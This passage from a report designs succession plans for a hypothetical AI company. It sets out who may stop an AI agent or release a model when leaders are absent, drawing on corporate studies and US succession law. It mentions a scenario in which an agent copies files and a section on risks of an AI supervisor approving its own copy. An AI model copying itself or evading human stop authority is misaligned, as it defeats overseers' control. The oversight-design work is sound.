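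These numbers use the rate for chief executives for a head of safety, a head of security and three others, whose real rates could be higher or lower. They also use the same rate every year, though in practice it rises with a leader's age and jumps when the company gets into trouble.

### Why losses come together

A company can lose several leaders at once, because they travel together, work in the same building and resign over the same disputes. In more than half of the chief executive changes that Cvijanović and colleagues studied, other executives left afterwards. In one week of May 2024, OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him. A similar loss at Wexcombe would remove the chief scientist and the head of safety, the two people who best understand the model's dangers.

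When losses come together, the table overstates the chance that a company loses anybody, because several departures may belong to one event. If all six people at Wexcombe always left together, the yearly chance of a loss would be 11% instead of 50%. The table also doesn't show how bad losing all six at once would be.

Even a small chance of losing two leaders in the same accident can greatly increase the expected time that both posts are empty. Suppose the chief executive and the president each have a 4% yearly chance of an abrupt loss, and each vacancy lasts 90 days. Each post is then empty about 1% of the time. If the losses are independent, both are empty about 0.01% of the time, or some 50 minutes in an average year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that a single accident kills both adds more than two hours to that average.

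A company can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping the two people off the same plane. Air accidents were a relatively common cause of death among the national leaders studied in *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005). Separate flights don't protect against a mass resignation, so at least one successor needs to be someone who would probably stay if the others left. If a key is split among several people, losing several of them at once may also leave too few to use it.

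### What happens to companies that lose a leader by chance

Troubled companies change chief executives more often, so comparing companies that made a change with companies that didn't is a poor way to measure the harm from losing a leader. FM magazine's *The cost of a forced CEO succession* (2015) reports research on the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, which found that median shareholder returns fell by 13% in the year before an unplanned dismissal, so the dismissal can't have caused that fall. Illness and accidental death are more useful to researchers because they mostly affect good and bad companies alike.

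*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) covers 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 and compares each firm's results while its chief executive was in hospital with its results under the same person at other times. Because the firm and its leader stay the same, the comparison avoids the problem that good firms may attract good leaders. Profitability and investment were both lower during the hospital stays. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, for growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff.

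Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. In an earlier working paper, also called *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that performance declined after a chief executive died but not after a board member did. Most of these firms were small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, so one person's absence may have mattered more than it would in a large company.

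Of all these studies, the hospital one comes closest to incapacity, such as a chief executive's stroke.

The evidence on sudden deaths is more mixed. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 1.72% on the day the death was announced. Over four days the average fall was 1.02%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Reactions also varied widely, with the price dropping by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rising by at least 11% in another tenth.

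| Who died suddenly | Average change in share price over four days |
|---|---|
| Young founder | −5.9% |
| Old founder | +7.0% |
| Chief executive of a company listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Chief executive of a longer-listed company | +0.7% |

Investors' first reactions predicted fairly well how companies would do. Over the next three years, companies in the third with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average operating performance didn't change significantly, because declines at some companies offset gains at others.

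The change in a company's share price after its leader dies mainly reflects how investors compare the old leader with the expected successor. If they think the successor will do better, the price can rise even if the company was in confusion for a week with nobody in charge. The study therefore doesn't isolate the harm caused by an empty post, and a small average effect isn't evidence that gaps are harmless.

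Jenter and colleagues also cite two studies, of Norwegian and US startups, in which the entrepreneur's death badly damaged the company's survival, growth and profitability. AI companies have far more money and staff than an ordinary startup, but several still have their founders.

### Whether delay and planning make a difference

Taking time to choose a successor may help. In *Worth the wait?*, Rivolta (2018) found that delay after an unplanned departure was associated with stronger performance on average. The exceptions included companies with volatile share prices and companies whose chief executive had been hired away. Delay mattered most at companies without a succession plan.

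A company searching for a permanent chief executive usually has somebody running it in the meantime, so its experience doesn't show that an AI company can safely leave its stop authority vacant for a few months. The board can take its time over the permanent appointment as long as an acting holder can give orders from the first hour. The effect of a long search is also uncertain, because a healthy company can take longer over it than one in crisis.

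Advance warning of a departure also seems to help. *Does Lead Time in CEO Succession Matter?* (Rivolta, 2018) found that planned retirements between 1999 and 2008 had longer lead times and lower disruption costs than departures through death or illness. However, retirements also differ from deaths in ways unrelated to notice.

Cvijanović and colleagues compared chief executive changes at companies that had disclosed a written succession plan at least a year earlier with changes at companies that had not. Only 12.9% of the changes in their sample followed such a plan. Across the full sample, companies with plans were 6.6 percentage points less likely to force out a chief executive and 7.1 points less likely to appoint an interim one. The results were nearly the same when the researchers matched 427 of the changes that followed a plan with 1,103 changes at similar companies in the same industry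 and year. Companies with plans also had steadier share prices in the new leader's first year.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the plans caused the smoother handovers. Matching accounts only for differences the researchers could observe, and a competent board may be good both at writing plans and at avoiding crises. The researchers also counted a change as planned only if the company mentioned the plan when describing it, so a company that abandoned its plan in a panic would have been counted as having none. They say companies followed their plans in virtually all cases, which would make the resulting bias small.

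The plans were also quite different from what Wexcombe needs. They described how a board would look for candidates but didn't name any, and they didn't have to specify who could shut down a computer system that evening.

Cvijanović and colleagues concluded that companies with succession plans were readier to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly. An AI company's board with such a plan could likewise be readier to dismiss a leader who broke safety commitments, or one who insisted on keeping them.

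### Leaders of states

Jones and Olken asked a similar question about countries. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and 105 of those leaders died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since political or economic trouble might have prompted them, and kept the 57 deaths from natural causes or accidents for which they had enough data. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

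Good leaders and bad leaders both die, so the average change should be close to zero even if leaders matter a great deal. It was. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually *large* in either direction, using

J = (1/Z) Σ (POST_i − PRE_i)² / (2σ_i²/T).

Z is the number of deaths, PRE_i and POST_i are average growth before and after death *i*, T is five years, and σ_i² is the normal yearly variance of growth in that country. The denominator is how much the two averages would differ by chance alone, so J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

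For all 57 deaths, J was 1.31. For autocrats it was 1.62, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. Leaders of democracies had no detectable effect on growth.

They explain the difference by how freely the leader can act. A new president who needs the support of a legislature, a party and the voters can't easily reverse the old president's policies, but an autocrat's successor often can. Results from within the autocracies support this explanation, since the effects were strong in those without political parties and undetectable in those with them. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party state. After he died in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and the economy grew by 2.4% a year.

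The economists Easterly and Pennings dispute the contrast. They estimated the effects of individual leaders on growth and found that non-democratic leaders were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect. The role of constraints is plausible, but the evidence for it is less settled than it appears from the 2005 numbers.

Assassinations give a second test. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. When an attempt killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than when the attempt failed. Killings also changed the intensity of small-scale conflicts. Removing one person can therefore change a whole system's rules, at least where that person was keeping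 them in place.

A company with a controlling founder resembles an autocracy in this respect. Losing Mark Zuckerberg would probably change Meta more than losing a hired chief executive would change a company with a strong board. These studies don't show whether the change would be for the better.

### How far the figures carry over to AI companies

The profit and share-price studies could be misleading about oversight. An AI company's share price might rise after the death of a chief executive who often delayed releases for extra safety tests, because investors expect the successor to release models faster. A loss for oversight would then appear in the data as a gain. The finding that other executives' illnesses don't affect profits also doesn't tell us whether oversight suffered. Wexcombe's head of security could spend a month in hospital without the company losing any sales, even though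 nobody else could use the administrator accounts.

The timescales in these studies are also wrong for detecting a short gap, such as a weekend when nobody could stop an agent. Jenter and colleagues measured share prices over several days and company performance over years, and Jones and Olken left out the whole year in which the leader died.

The turnover rates have a different problem, because chief executives of AI companies are a small and unusual group. Departing chief executives in Spencer Stuart's sample were almost 62 on average, and many were presumably retiring. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are in their early forties. Retirement should be rare among such people for some time, so 11% looks too high for them. But bitter disagreements about safety and hard competition for senior staff in their industry could push turnover up.

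The companies' own history is too short to establish how often they lose leaders. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about twelve company-years and one abrupt loss of a chief executive, Altman's dismissal in 2023. That gives an estimate of 8% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 38%, so the record is compatible with almost any rate a planner might have guessed beforehand.

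Wexcombe can tell where most of its gaps will come from without knowing exactly how often it will lose a chief executive. With a 4% yearly chance of an abrupt loss and a 63-hour gap after each one, the company would average about two and a half hours a year without anyone who could order a stop. If the chief executive also takes twenty ten-hour flights a year without a working connection, those add 200 hours. Even if every abrupt loss left a 90-day gap, such losses would average only 86 hours a year. Wexcombe would therefore need a deputy with stop authority mostly for routine absences.

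The average counts every hour as equally dangerous, so it understates the danger of the rarer losses. A flight makes the chief executive unavailable at a more or less random moment, but a dismissal over a disputed release happens just when the company has to decide whether to stop the model.

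## Writing an order of succession and delegating powers in advance

A company can settle most of a handover by writing two or three pages in advance. It must specify who takes over each power and what event triggers the transfer. US federal departments must keep such documents, and their method suits a company fairly well.

### The federal method

Under FEMA's directive, a department first lists its essential functions, the work it must keep doing or quickly resume after a disruption. It then makes one official accountable for each function. That official studies what could interrupt the function and what the consequences would be. How long a function can stop varies widely, and some can't stop at all.

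FEMA requires the order of succession to list at least three posts that can succeed each leader. Where possible, one of these posts should be held by an "out of area successor", who works far from headquarters and from the other successors. The department also needs criteria for starting the handover, a procedure for telling staff that it has happened, and a copy of the order at every alternate site.

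FEMA also prefers written delegations to name posts rather than individuals, but accepts that some must name individuals because the task requires particular training or certification. A company could get the benefits of both by naming a post and requiring its holder to learn to use the shutdown console before starting the job.

Finally, the department sets a time for resuming work. FEMA's sample appointment letter gives emergency staff 12 hours to resume essential functions and warns that they may spend up to 30 days at the alternate site. The directive also allows 12 hours to account for continuity staff and five days to account for every employee in the affected area.

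Twelve hours is far too long to wait before stopping an AI agent. A better comparison is CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a declassified CIA review that found the system cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Wexcombe could reasonably allow ten minutes to find someone who can order a stop and another ten to find someone with the keys, while a release can wait a week.

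FEMA (2024) also offers private companies guidance based on the same approach.

### The presidential line

The US presidential line of succession is long and public, and lawyers have criticised it for decades. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, if the country has neither a president nor a vice president, the Speaker of the House acts as president. The president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, comes next. Cabinet members follow in the order Congress created their departments.

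When Harry Truman became president in 1945, he had no vice president, so under the law of the time his secretary of state was next in line. Truman thought it undemocratic for a president to appoint his own successor, so he asked for the Speaker of the House to be placed ahead of the secretary of state in the line of succession.

The Constitution lets Congress choose which "Officer" will act as president. The legal scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar argued in *Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?* (1995) that this word excludes members of Congress. They also pointed out that a Speaker who would gain the presidency has a conflict of interest when the House considers impeaching a president. But the Congress of 1792 put both legislative leaders in the first line of succession, over James Madison's objection. No court has settled the question, and the first ruling might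 have to come while the presidency is in dispute.

Wexcombe's committee chair is in a similar position to the Speaker. The chair supervises the chief executive, seems neutral and would be a popular choice to step in. But if the chair became acting chief executive, nobody independent would be left to check the safety commitments.

The 1947 line of succession can also change the party in power by accident. Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned in October 1973, during the Watergate scandal. For about eight weeks, the person next in line to Richard Nixon, a Republican, was the Democratic Speaker, Carl Albert. Nixon's death in those weeks could have given the presidency to the party that had lost the previous year's election. An AI company would face a similar problem if a cautious chief executive's automatic successor wanted to release models faster.

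Another problem, known as bumping, is that a Cabinet member who becomes acting president must give way if a new Speaker or president pro tempore later claims the office. The House could therefore replace that acting president during a crisis by electing a Speaker, and the threat alone would give it leverage over them.

Almost everyone in the US presidential line of succession works in Washington, so one attack could kill them all. The government keeps one eligible official away from events such as the State of the Union address, but this "designated survivor" offers no protection on an ordinary working day.

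After the attacks of September 2001, two Washington think tanks set up a private group, the Continuity of Government Commission, which reviewed these problems in a 2009 report. It recommended removing congressional leaders from the line of presidential succession and creating new offices outside Washington, to be filled by people the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It also pointed out that the law has no good procedure for dealing with a disabled president when there is no vice president, because the Twenty-fifth Amendment requires the vice president's agreement.

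Removing the legislators from the line of succession would deal with the constitutional doubt, bumping, and most of the risk of a change of party. But everybody left in the line would owe their job to the president, which was Truman's worry. A company faces the same choice between successors whom the leader appointed and successors who might reverse the leader's policies.

### Time limits on acting officials

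The Vacancies Reform Act covers most executive posts that need Senate confirmation. The "first assistant" to an office, usually its top deputy, takes over automatically, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

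The automatic rule fails if an office has several deputies of equal rank. A federal court found in 2022 that the National Park Service had no first assistant because its deputy directors ranked equally, so none of them automatically became acting director. A company with two co-presidents could have the same problem.

An acting official can normally serve for 210 days. This period starts when the office becomes vacant, and replacing the acting official doesn't restart it. The acting official can also serve while the Senate considers a first or second nominee, and for another 210 days after each nomination fails. Two failed nominations could allow 630 days of acting service, plus the time the Senate spent considering them.

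These limits don't apply when sickness causes the vacancy, as the *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from GAO, Congress's auditor, also note. The exception makes sense for an official who will probably recover, but the same exception in a company's rules could let an acting chief executive serve for years while the permanent one is in a coma.

The Act is also meant to stop people from using an acting post to win the permanent one. A nominee usually can't serve as the acting official, although long-standing or Senate-confirmed first assistants can. In 2017, Noel Francisco was acting Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, when President Trump announced plans to nominate him for the permanent job. Francisco moved to another role and Jeffrey Wall became acting Solicitor General, probably to comply with this rule.

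If someone exercises an office's exclusive duties without meeting the Act's conditions, those actions have no legal force and the agency can't approve them afterwards. Wexcombe should copy this rule for releases but not for stops, because an engineer who had to check the caller's legal position before halting an agent would lose valuable minutes. Staff should obey a stop order that appears valid and check the caller's authority afterwards.

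The company also has to decide what happens when an acting holder's time runs out. Under the Act, the office then stays vacant and only the head of the agency can perform its exclusive duties. If the vacant office is that of the agency head, nobody can perform them. Agencies have used delegations to avoid this restriction, and courts disagree about how much they may delegate this way. An expiry date is a reasonable safeguard on release authority, but stop authority should pass to the next person on the list instead of lapsing.

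According to the Congressional Research Service's report, some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers an official who was fired. A company can avoid that dispute by listing removal among the events that start a handover. In a 2020 case also covered in the report, a court held that an acting secretary of homeland security could not use the secretary's power to change the department's order of succession. A company needs the same restriction, or an acting chief executive could put an ally next in line.

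### What Delaware law provides

Suppose Wexcombe, like many large US companies, is a Delaware corporation. Section 110 of the Delaware Code lets the board adopt emergency bylaws that replace the ordinary rules for its meetings during a disaster. The section covers attacks on the United States or on a place where the company operates, nuclear disasters, and catastrophes such as pandemics. These bylaws can let any officer call a board meeting, and can make a vote valid even if only one director attends. The board can also set lines of succession for officers who become unable to work during the emergency.

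If too few directors are available, people on a list that the board approved earlier can count as directors for that meeting. If the emergency bylaws don't cover this, the officers present fill the missing places in order of rank. At a frontier AI company, this default could put executives who want a release on the board that should be restraining them. If Wexcombe had seven directors and needed four for a valid meeting, and an earthquake left only two reachable, the president and the chief scientist could become temporary directors. An approved list that starts with retired independent directors would be better.

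Section 110 wouldn't help with the most likely ways of losing a leader. A stroke, a resignation or a dismissal is hardly the kind of catastrophe the section describes, so the emergency bylaws would not come into force. The section also doesn't establish who decides that an emergency has begun, which could cause a dispute if the possible catastrophe were the company's own model escaping.

When the company loses a leader in ordinary circumstances, it can use the rules in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. A vacant office is filled as the bylaws provide, or by the board if the bylaws don't cover it. Directors can meet by telephone, and the board can appoint alternates for committee members. But a chief executive in intensive care hasn't vacated the office, so the board should also pass a resolution that gives the successors specific duties whenever the chief executive can't act.

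### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train many frontier models, lost its chief executive and got him back within eleven days. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, the board said on Sunday 8 November that it would investigate Jensen Huang's relationship with a technology executive. The following Thursday, Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect.

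Nvidia announced his replacement at the same time, so the public saw no gap. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. She was to serve until the board found a permanent successor. The announcement mentioned no limits on her powers, and the board did not publish any elsewhere. Harvey Jones became the company's first board chair.

On 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, after meetings with him and advice from senior levels of the US government. Holt (2026) notes in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately* that the board had previously not intended to bring him back. Huang returned under closer supervision. Jones stayed as chair, the investigation continued, and Nvidia had set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks.

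The board made the appointment quickly, but it had four days of public warning, which it would not have if a leader had a stroke. Even a resignation can be reversed, as this one was. An interim leader with unlimited powers could do a lot in eleven days that a returning leader couldn't undo. At a frontier AI company, that might include publishing model weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

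An AI company could face another problem if an acting leader holds two jobs, as Kress did. If Wexcombe's head of safety became acting chief executive while keeping the old post, the same person would both test a model and approve its release. Anyone who takes an acting post should therefore hand any job that serves as a check on that post to somebody else.

### Choosing the successors

An automatic successor can act at once, and staff know in advance whose orders to follow. But the list was written before the crisis, perhaps years before, and the next person on it may be a poor choice to handle it. The board can choose more carefully if enough directors can meet and agree. The Vacancies Act combines both methods by having a deputy take over automatically but letting the President choose someone else. An AI company could instead use a different method for each power, so that the power to stop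 a system passes automatically but releasing one requires a board decision.

The best successor is rarely the same person for every power. A company's president may be excellent at reassuring customers but very bad at judging whether an AI agent is copying itself. A single deputy for everything, which was Nvidia's solution, is easiest to remember, but it gives one person every power after the loss of one leader. Separate successors are harder to remember, so staff need a one-page version of the order of succession that lists each post with a current name and telephone number.

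More names help only up to a point. Let *p* be the chance that any one successor can't be reached within ten minutes, and *q* the chance that a single event, such as a power failure at headquarters, makes all of them unreachable. If the other causes are independent, the chance that nobody on a list of *n* people can be reached is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*^*n*.

With illustrative values of 10% for *p* and 1% for *q*, the chance is 10.9% for one name, 2.0% for two, 1.1% for three and just over 1.0% for four. Adding a fourth name helps much less than moving one of the three people to another site, which would cut the chance to about 0.2% if it reduced *q* to 0.1%. FEMA's minimum of three posts, one of them far away, looks about right on these assumptions.

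The company must also decide whether someone who gains from a vacancy may fill it. Excluding everyone who could benefit would leave almost no one, because most good successors are also good candidates for the permanent job. But misusing release authority is more dangerous than misusing stop authority. A successor who helped force out a cautious leader might use release authority to approve the model they had argued about. If the same person misused stop authority, the company would lose money and time but could usually recover. Wexcombe can therefore apply the exclusion only to release authority.

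### An AI model as successor

Sam Altman has suggested that OpenAI's next leader could be an AI system. In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (Cowen, 2025), he said "shame on me" if OpenAI does not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied that he meant all of it. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he repeated the idea to *Forbes* and said he would never stand in its way.

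The remark is genuine, but it's an ambition, not yet an order of succession. Altman gave no date and told Cowen he found the idea a useful thought experiment for designing the company.

He argues that an AI system will one day run OpenAI much better than he can, and that a company trying to build such systems should be the most willing to use one. Continuity is another practical reason to use one. A model can't have a stroke or be out of reach on a flight, it can work at both sites at once, and it could read every log before deciding whether to stop an agent. A company could also test its decisions on thousands of invented emergencies, which it can't do with a human deputy.

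These advantages hold for much of a chief executive's work, but they are weaker for oversight authority, because the AI system in charge might have to decide whether to shut down itself or a copy. If the supervisor runs on the same weights as the agent it oversees, a fault that makes the agent dangerous may also make the supervisor approve of what the agent is doing. Ditz and colleagues require an overseer to have fitting intentions as well as understanding, and developers can't yet verify a model's intentions reliably enough to give it the final decision.

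Unlike a person, an AI successor could also be secretly retrained or have its instructions changed, and anyone who did this would gain control of the company without winning a vote. Wexcombe would need people who could recognise that this had happened and take the powers back, so it would still need a human order of succession.

Delaware law requires directors to be "natural persons", so an AI system can't sit on the board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The law has no such wording for officers, so the legal position of an AI chief executive is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the board of a government-run AI project approve firm limits on AI systems' authority, and a company could do the same. Wexcombe's limit would allow a model to warn the people on the list but not to be on the list itself.

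### Wexcombe's order

Wexcombe creates three posts for its order of succession. A deputy head of security and a second-site operations manager work at the second site, and a head of computing works at headquarters.

| Power | Usual holder | Successors, in order | When it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Chief executive | Head of safety; chief scientist; president | Automatically, after ten minutes without an answer |
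| Release authority | Chief executive | Nobody until the board chooses an acting holder | By a board vote, for 30 days at a time |
| Key access | Head of security | Deputy head of security; head of computing; second-site operations manager | Automatically, after ten minutes without an answer |

The head of safety is first in line for stop authority, because that person tests the models and works eight time zones from headquarters. The chief scientist knows the model best and is second. The president is third and knows much less about it, but may be the only one left if the other two resign over the same dispute.

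Stop authority passes to the successor if the chief executive fails for ten minutes to answer either of two separate channels, such as a mobile call and a satellite phone. Nobody has to establish whether the chief executive is dead, ill or on a plane. After giving a stop order, the successor tries both channels once more, and the authority returns when the chief executive answers. If the chief executive has died, resigned or lost the job, the successor doesn't have to wait.

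The delegation itself can be short:

> If the chief executive does not answer on two separate channels within ten minutes, the head of safety may stop any model or agent. This power does not include restarting one, approving a release or changing this order. If the head of safety cannot be reached either, the power passes to the next post on the list.

Release authority doesn't pass to anyone automatically, a deliberate departure from FEMA's rule. During the holder's routine absences, releases wait. If the holder is unavailable for longer, the board meets and chooses an acting holder. It can't choose a candidate for the permanent job, anyone who helped to force out the previous leader, or the head of safety, whose tests the acting holder must consider. The acting holder takes on every existing safety commitment, and the power lapses after 30 days unless the board votes again.

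This rule will sometimes cause costly delays. Release authority includes the authority to restart a model, so if someone stops Wexcombe's main product on the night the chief executive dies, customers may have to wait until the board meets. If the board appoints an alternate for the committee chair in advance, it is more likely that somebody can convene that meeting quickly.

The successors for key access can use the keys to stop a model only on an order from whoever holds stop authority, and to deploy one only on an order from whoever holds release authority. The deputy head of security is first in line so that the second site has both a person who can order a stop and a person who can carry it out, even if a fire or an attack makes everyone at headquarters unreachable.

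Under this order of succession, the chief executive's stroke on Friday evening has a different result. On Saturday, the head of safety sees the agent copying files, tries both channels and orders a stop ten minutes later. The head of security, who could always cut the agent off, now has an instruction to do it.

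## Deciding that a leader can no longer act

Wexcombe's head of safety can stop an agent after the chief executive has been silent for ten minutes, without knowing the reason. That is enough for one night, but within a few days somebody has to decide whether the chief executive can still do the job, because nobody can approve a release until the board chooses an acting holder. The decision is even harder when a leader still answers the phone but can no longer understand what is being asked.

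### Why incapacity is harder than death

An illness, unlike a death, can be hidden, and it may affect a leader's judgement only on some days. Robert Robins, a political scientist, and Henry Rothschild, a professor of medicine, made this point in a 1981 newspaper article, now in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Twenty-Fifth Amendment* folder. Brain injuries, minor strokes and drugs can cause an intermittent decline that only a few close aides notice. Robins and Rothschild expected many of those aides to hide it, some out of loyalty and some because they would lose their positions under a successor.

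Rivals can be tempted to exaggerate or exploit a leader's illness. A deputy who wants the top job can describe ordinary tiredness as illness, or use the leader's week in hospital to push through a decision the leader would have refused. A rule that lets colleagues act quickly makes it harder to hide a leader's incapacity, but it also makes this abuse easier.

### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

The US Constitution originally provided for a president's "inability" without specifying who would decide that it existed. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, added two procedures for deciding this.

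Section 3 of the 25th Amendment lets a US president hand over power voluntarily. The president tells the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate in writing that he can't do the job, and the vice president becomes acting president. The president takes power back by sending them a second letter.

Section 4 is for a president who can't or won't write the first letter:

1. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve. The vice president takes over immediately. Congress may create another body to replace the Cabinet in this role, but the vice president must still agree.
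2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists.
3. The vice president and the Cabinet majority then have four days to contest the reply. If they don't, the president returns.
4. If they do, Congress must assemble within 48 hours, unless it is already in session, and has 21 days to decide.
5. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both chambers vote that the president is unable to serve.

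The president also wins if Congress holds no vote or misses the deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2021) explains. If all 100 senators vote, 34 are enough to restore the president. This makes Section 4 a poor way to remove an unpopular president, since impeachment also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate but only a simple majority in the House.

The rule favors the vice president in the short term. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* says the framers apparently understood that the vice president would keep acting while Congress decided. The vice president and cabinet have four days to contest the president's return, and Congress has two days to assemble and 21 to vote, so a healthy president could be out of power for 27 days. *Part 5* of the same series notes that the framers acknowledged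 the procedure relied on the good faith of the officials using it. As of 2018, nobody had used Section 4.

Presidents have used the voluntary procedure for medical treatment.

| President | Procedure | Acting president | Time in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, 1985 | Cancer surgery | George H. W. Bush | Nearly 8 hours |
| George W. Bush, 2002 | Colonoscopy | Dick Cheney | 2 hours 15 minutes |
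| George W. Bush, 2007 | Colonoscopy | Dick Cheney | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | Colonoscopy | Kamala Harris | 1 hour 25 minutes |

Reagan followed the steps of Section 3 but wrote that he didn't think it was meant for such short absences. These were the easy cases, because each president knew beforehand when he would be unconscious and trusted the person taking over.

### Woodrow Wilson, 1919

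Wilson had a severe stroke on 2 October 1919 that paralysed his left side. His wife, Edith, and his doctor, Cary Grayson, kept nearly everyone away from him, and she decided which papers he saw. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, suggested that the vice president should take over. Grayson and the president's private secretary refused to certify that Wilson was disabled, and Vice President Thomas Marshall was unwilling to act without clear authority.

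In December, two senators visited Wilson to check his condition. He received them in bed with his paralysed arm under the covers and talked well enough to satisfy them. Two months later he forced Lansing to resign, complaining that Lansing had called Cabinet meetings without him. Wilson stayed in office for 17 months after the stroke, until March 1921. During that time the Senate twice rejected the Treaty of Versailles, though it might have done so even if he had been well.

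Everyone who could have established the truth either depended on Wilson or feared looking like a usurper. The senators' visit was also a poor test, because a person with serious brain damage can often manage a short conversation.

### Ronald Reagan, 1981

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel on the afternoon of 30 March 1981. Vice President Bush was on a plane over Texas with no secure voice link. Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put a tape recorder on the table. The Hoover Institution published excerpts from his tapes 20 years later.

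Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, had papers ready for a transfer of power. Reagan was unconscious in surgery and couldn't sign anything, so only Section 4 would have worked, but nobody used it. The columnist William Safire, drawing on a book by the journalist Laurence Barrett, wrote that a mid-level aide, Richard Darman, took the papers and locked them in his safe. Darman feared that discussing them would raise doubts about Reagan's health, and that the Cabinet might act.

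Four days later, Reagan had a fever and needed an examination that usually requires sedation, just as the CIA was warning of a possible Soviet invasion of Poland. Four aides secretly considered using the amendment, decided against it and asked the doctors to limit the painkiller. Safire objected that the decision belonged to the vice president and the Cabinet, who never got the chance to make it. The public couldn't judge either, because Reagan's wounds were far more serious than it had been told, according to the National Archives' *A Shaky, but Official, Signature*.

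After Reagan was shot, a spokesman failed to tell reporters who was running the government. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, hurried to the press room and announced, "I am in control here." He wrongly placed himself next in line after the vice president, ahead of the Speaker and the president pro tempore. He later told CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* that he had meant he was running the executive branch until Vice President Bush landed, not that he was succeeding the president.

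Haig also told reporters that no alert was necessary, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was ordering bomber crews to wait in their planes, which would save about four minutes if the shooting was part of a Soviet attack. The two men then argued about it in the Situation Room.

Weinberger's authority was clearer. The military chain of command ran from the president to the defence secretary, and a presidential adviser at the hospital had confirmed by telephone that Weinberger held command authority in Bush's absence. A Pentagon statement the next day said he had acted throughout "subject to the direction of President Reagan", which is hard to reconcile with Reagan having been under anaesthetic. His orders still took effect. An alternate named in advance worked better that afternoon than a procedure that required colleagues to declare their leader unfit.

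Reagan also lost the laminated card he needed to prove his identity before ordering a nuclear strike. It later turned up in a shoe, according to Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, or in a hospital plastic bag, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere*, though both could be true. The aide carrying the briefcase of war plans and communications equipment was left behind at the hotel, but Allen had a duplicate and another was near Bush. A company should likewise expect an unconscious leader's phone and security key to end up in a bag at a hospital.

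### Boris Yeltsin, 1996

Yeltsin won re-election as Russia's president in July 1996 while his staff hid a serious heart condition. *THE HEART OF THE MATTER* (Quinn-Judge, 1996) quotes a Moscow newspaper as saying the results would have been "substantially different" if voters had known. Yeltsin announced in September that he would have surgery.

Yeltsin first gave up only part of his authority. The defence, security and intelligence chiefs were to take their questions to the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, but Yeltsin kept control of nuclear weapons (Reeves, 1996, *Yeltsin to hand reins of power to PM*). Michael DeBakey, an American heart surgeon who examined him that month, later admitted having found him "considerably incapacitated", so Russia had left its most dangerous power with a very sick man.

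On 5 November, just before the operation, Yeltsin handed all his powers, including control of the nuclear arsenal, to Chernomyrdin (RFE/RL, 1996). He took them back by decree 23 hours later. His surgeon had said that doctors might need at least a week to estimate how quickly and fully he would recover, and The Christian Science Monitor's *A Troubled Russia Faces Four Months on Hold* predicted that the operation and its preparations would keep him from active duty for about four months.

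The transfer went well. It had a definite start and end, it covered nuclear authority explicitly, and Chernomyrdin returned the power when Yeltsin asked for it. The weakness was that Yeltsin alone decided when he was fit. Anatoly Chubais, the chief of staff who designed the transfer, also advised on the president's return, and he had his own interest in it because he had become very influential during the illness.

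### Illness at companies

A chief executive's employment contract usually contains a disability clause. Typically, the company can end the contract if illness has kept the executive from the main duties of the job for 90 to 180 days, and a doctor acceptable to both sides settles any disagreement. The long wait protects people from losing their jobs over a short illness, but it is far too long for a trigger for stop authority. Even 90 days is about 34 times as long as the weekend that worried Wexcombe.

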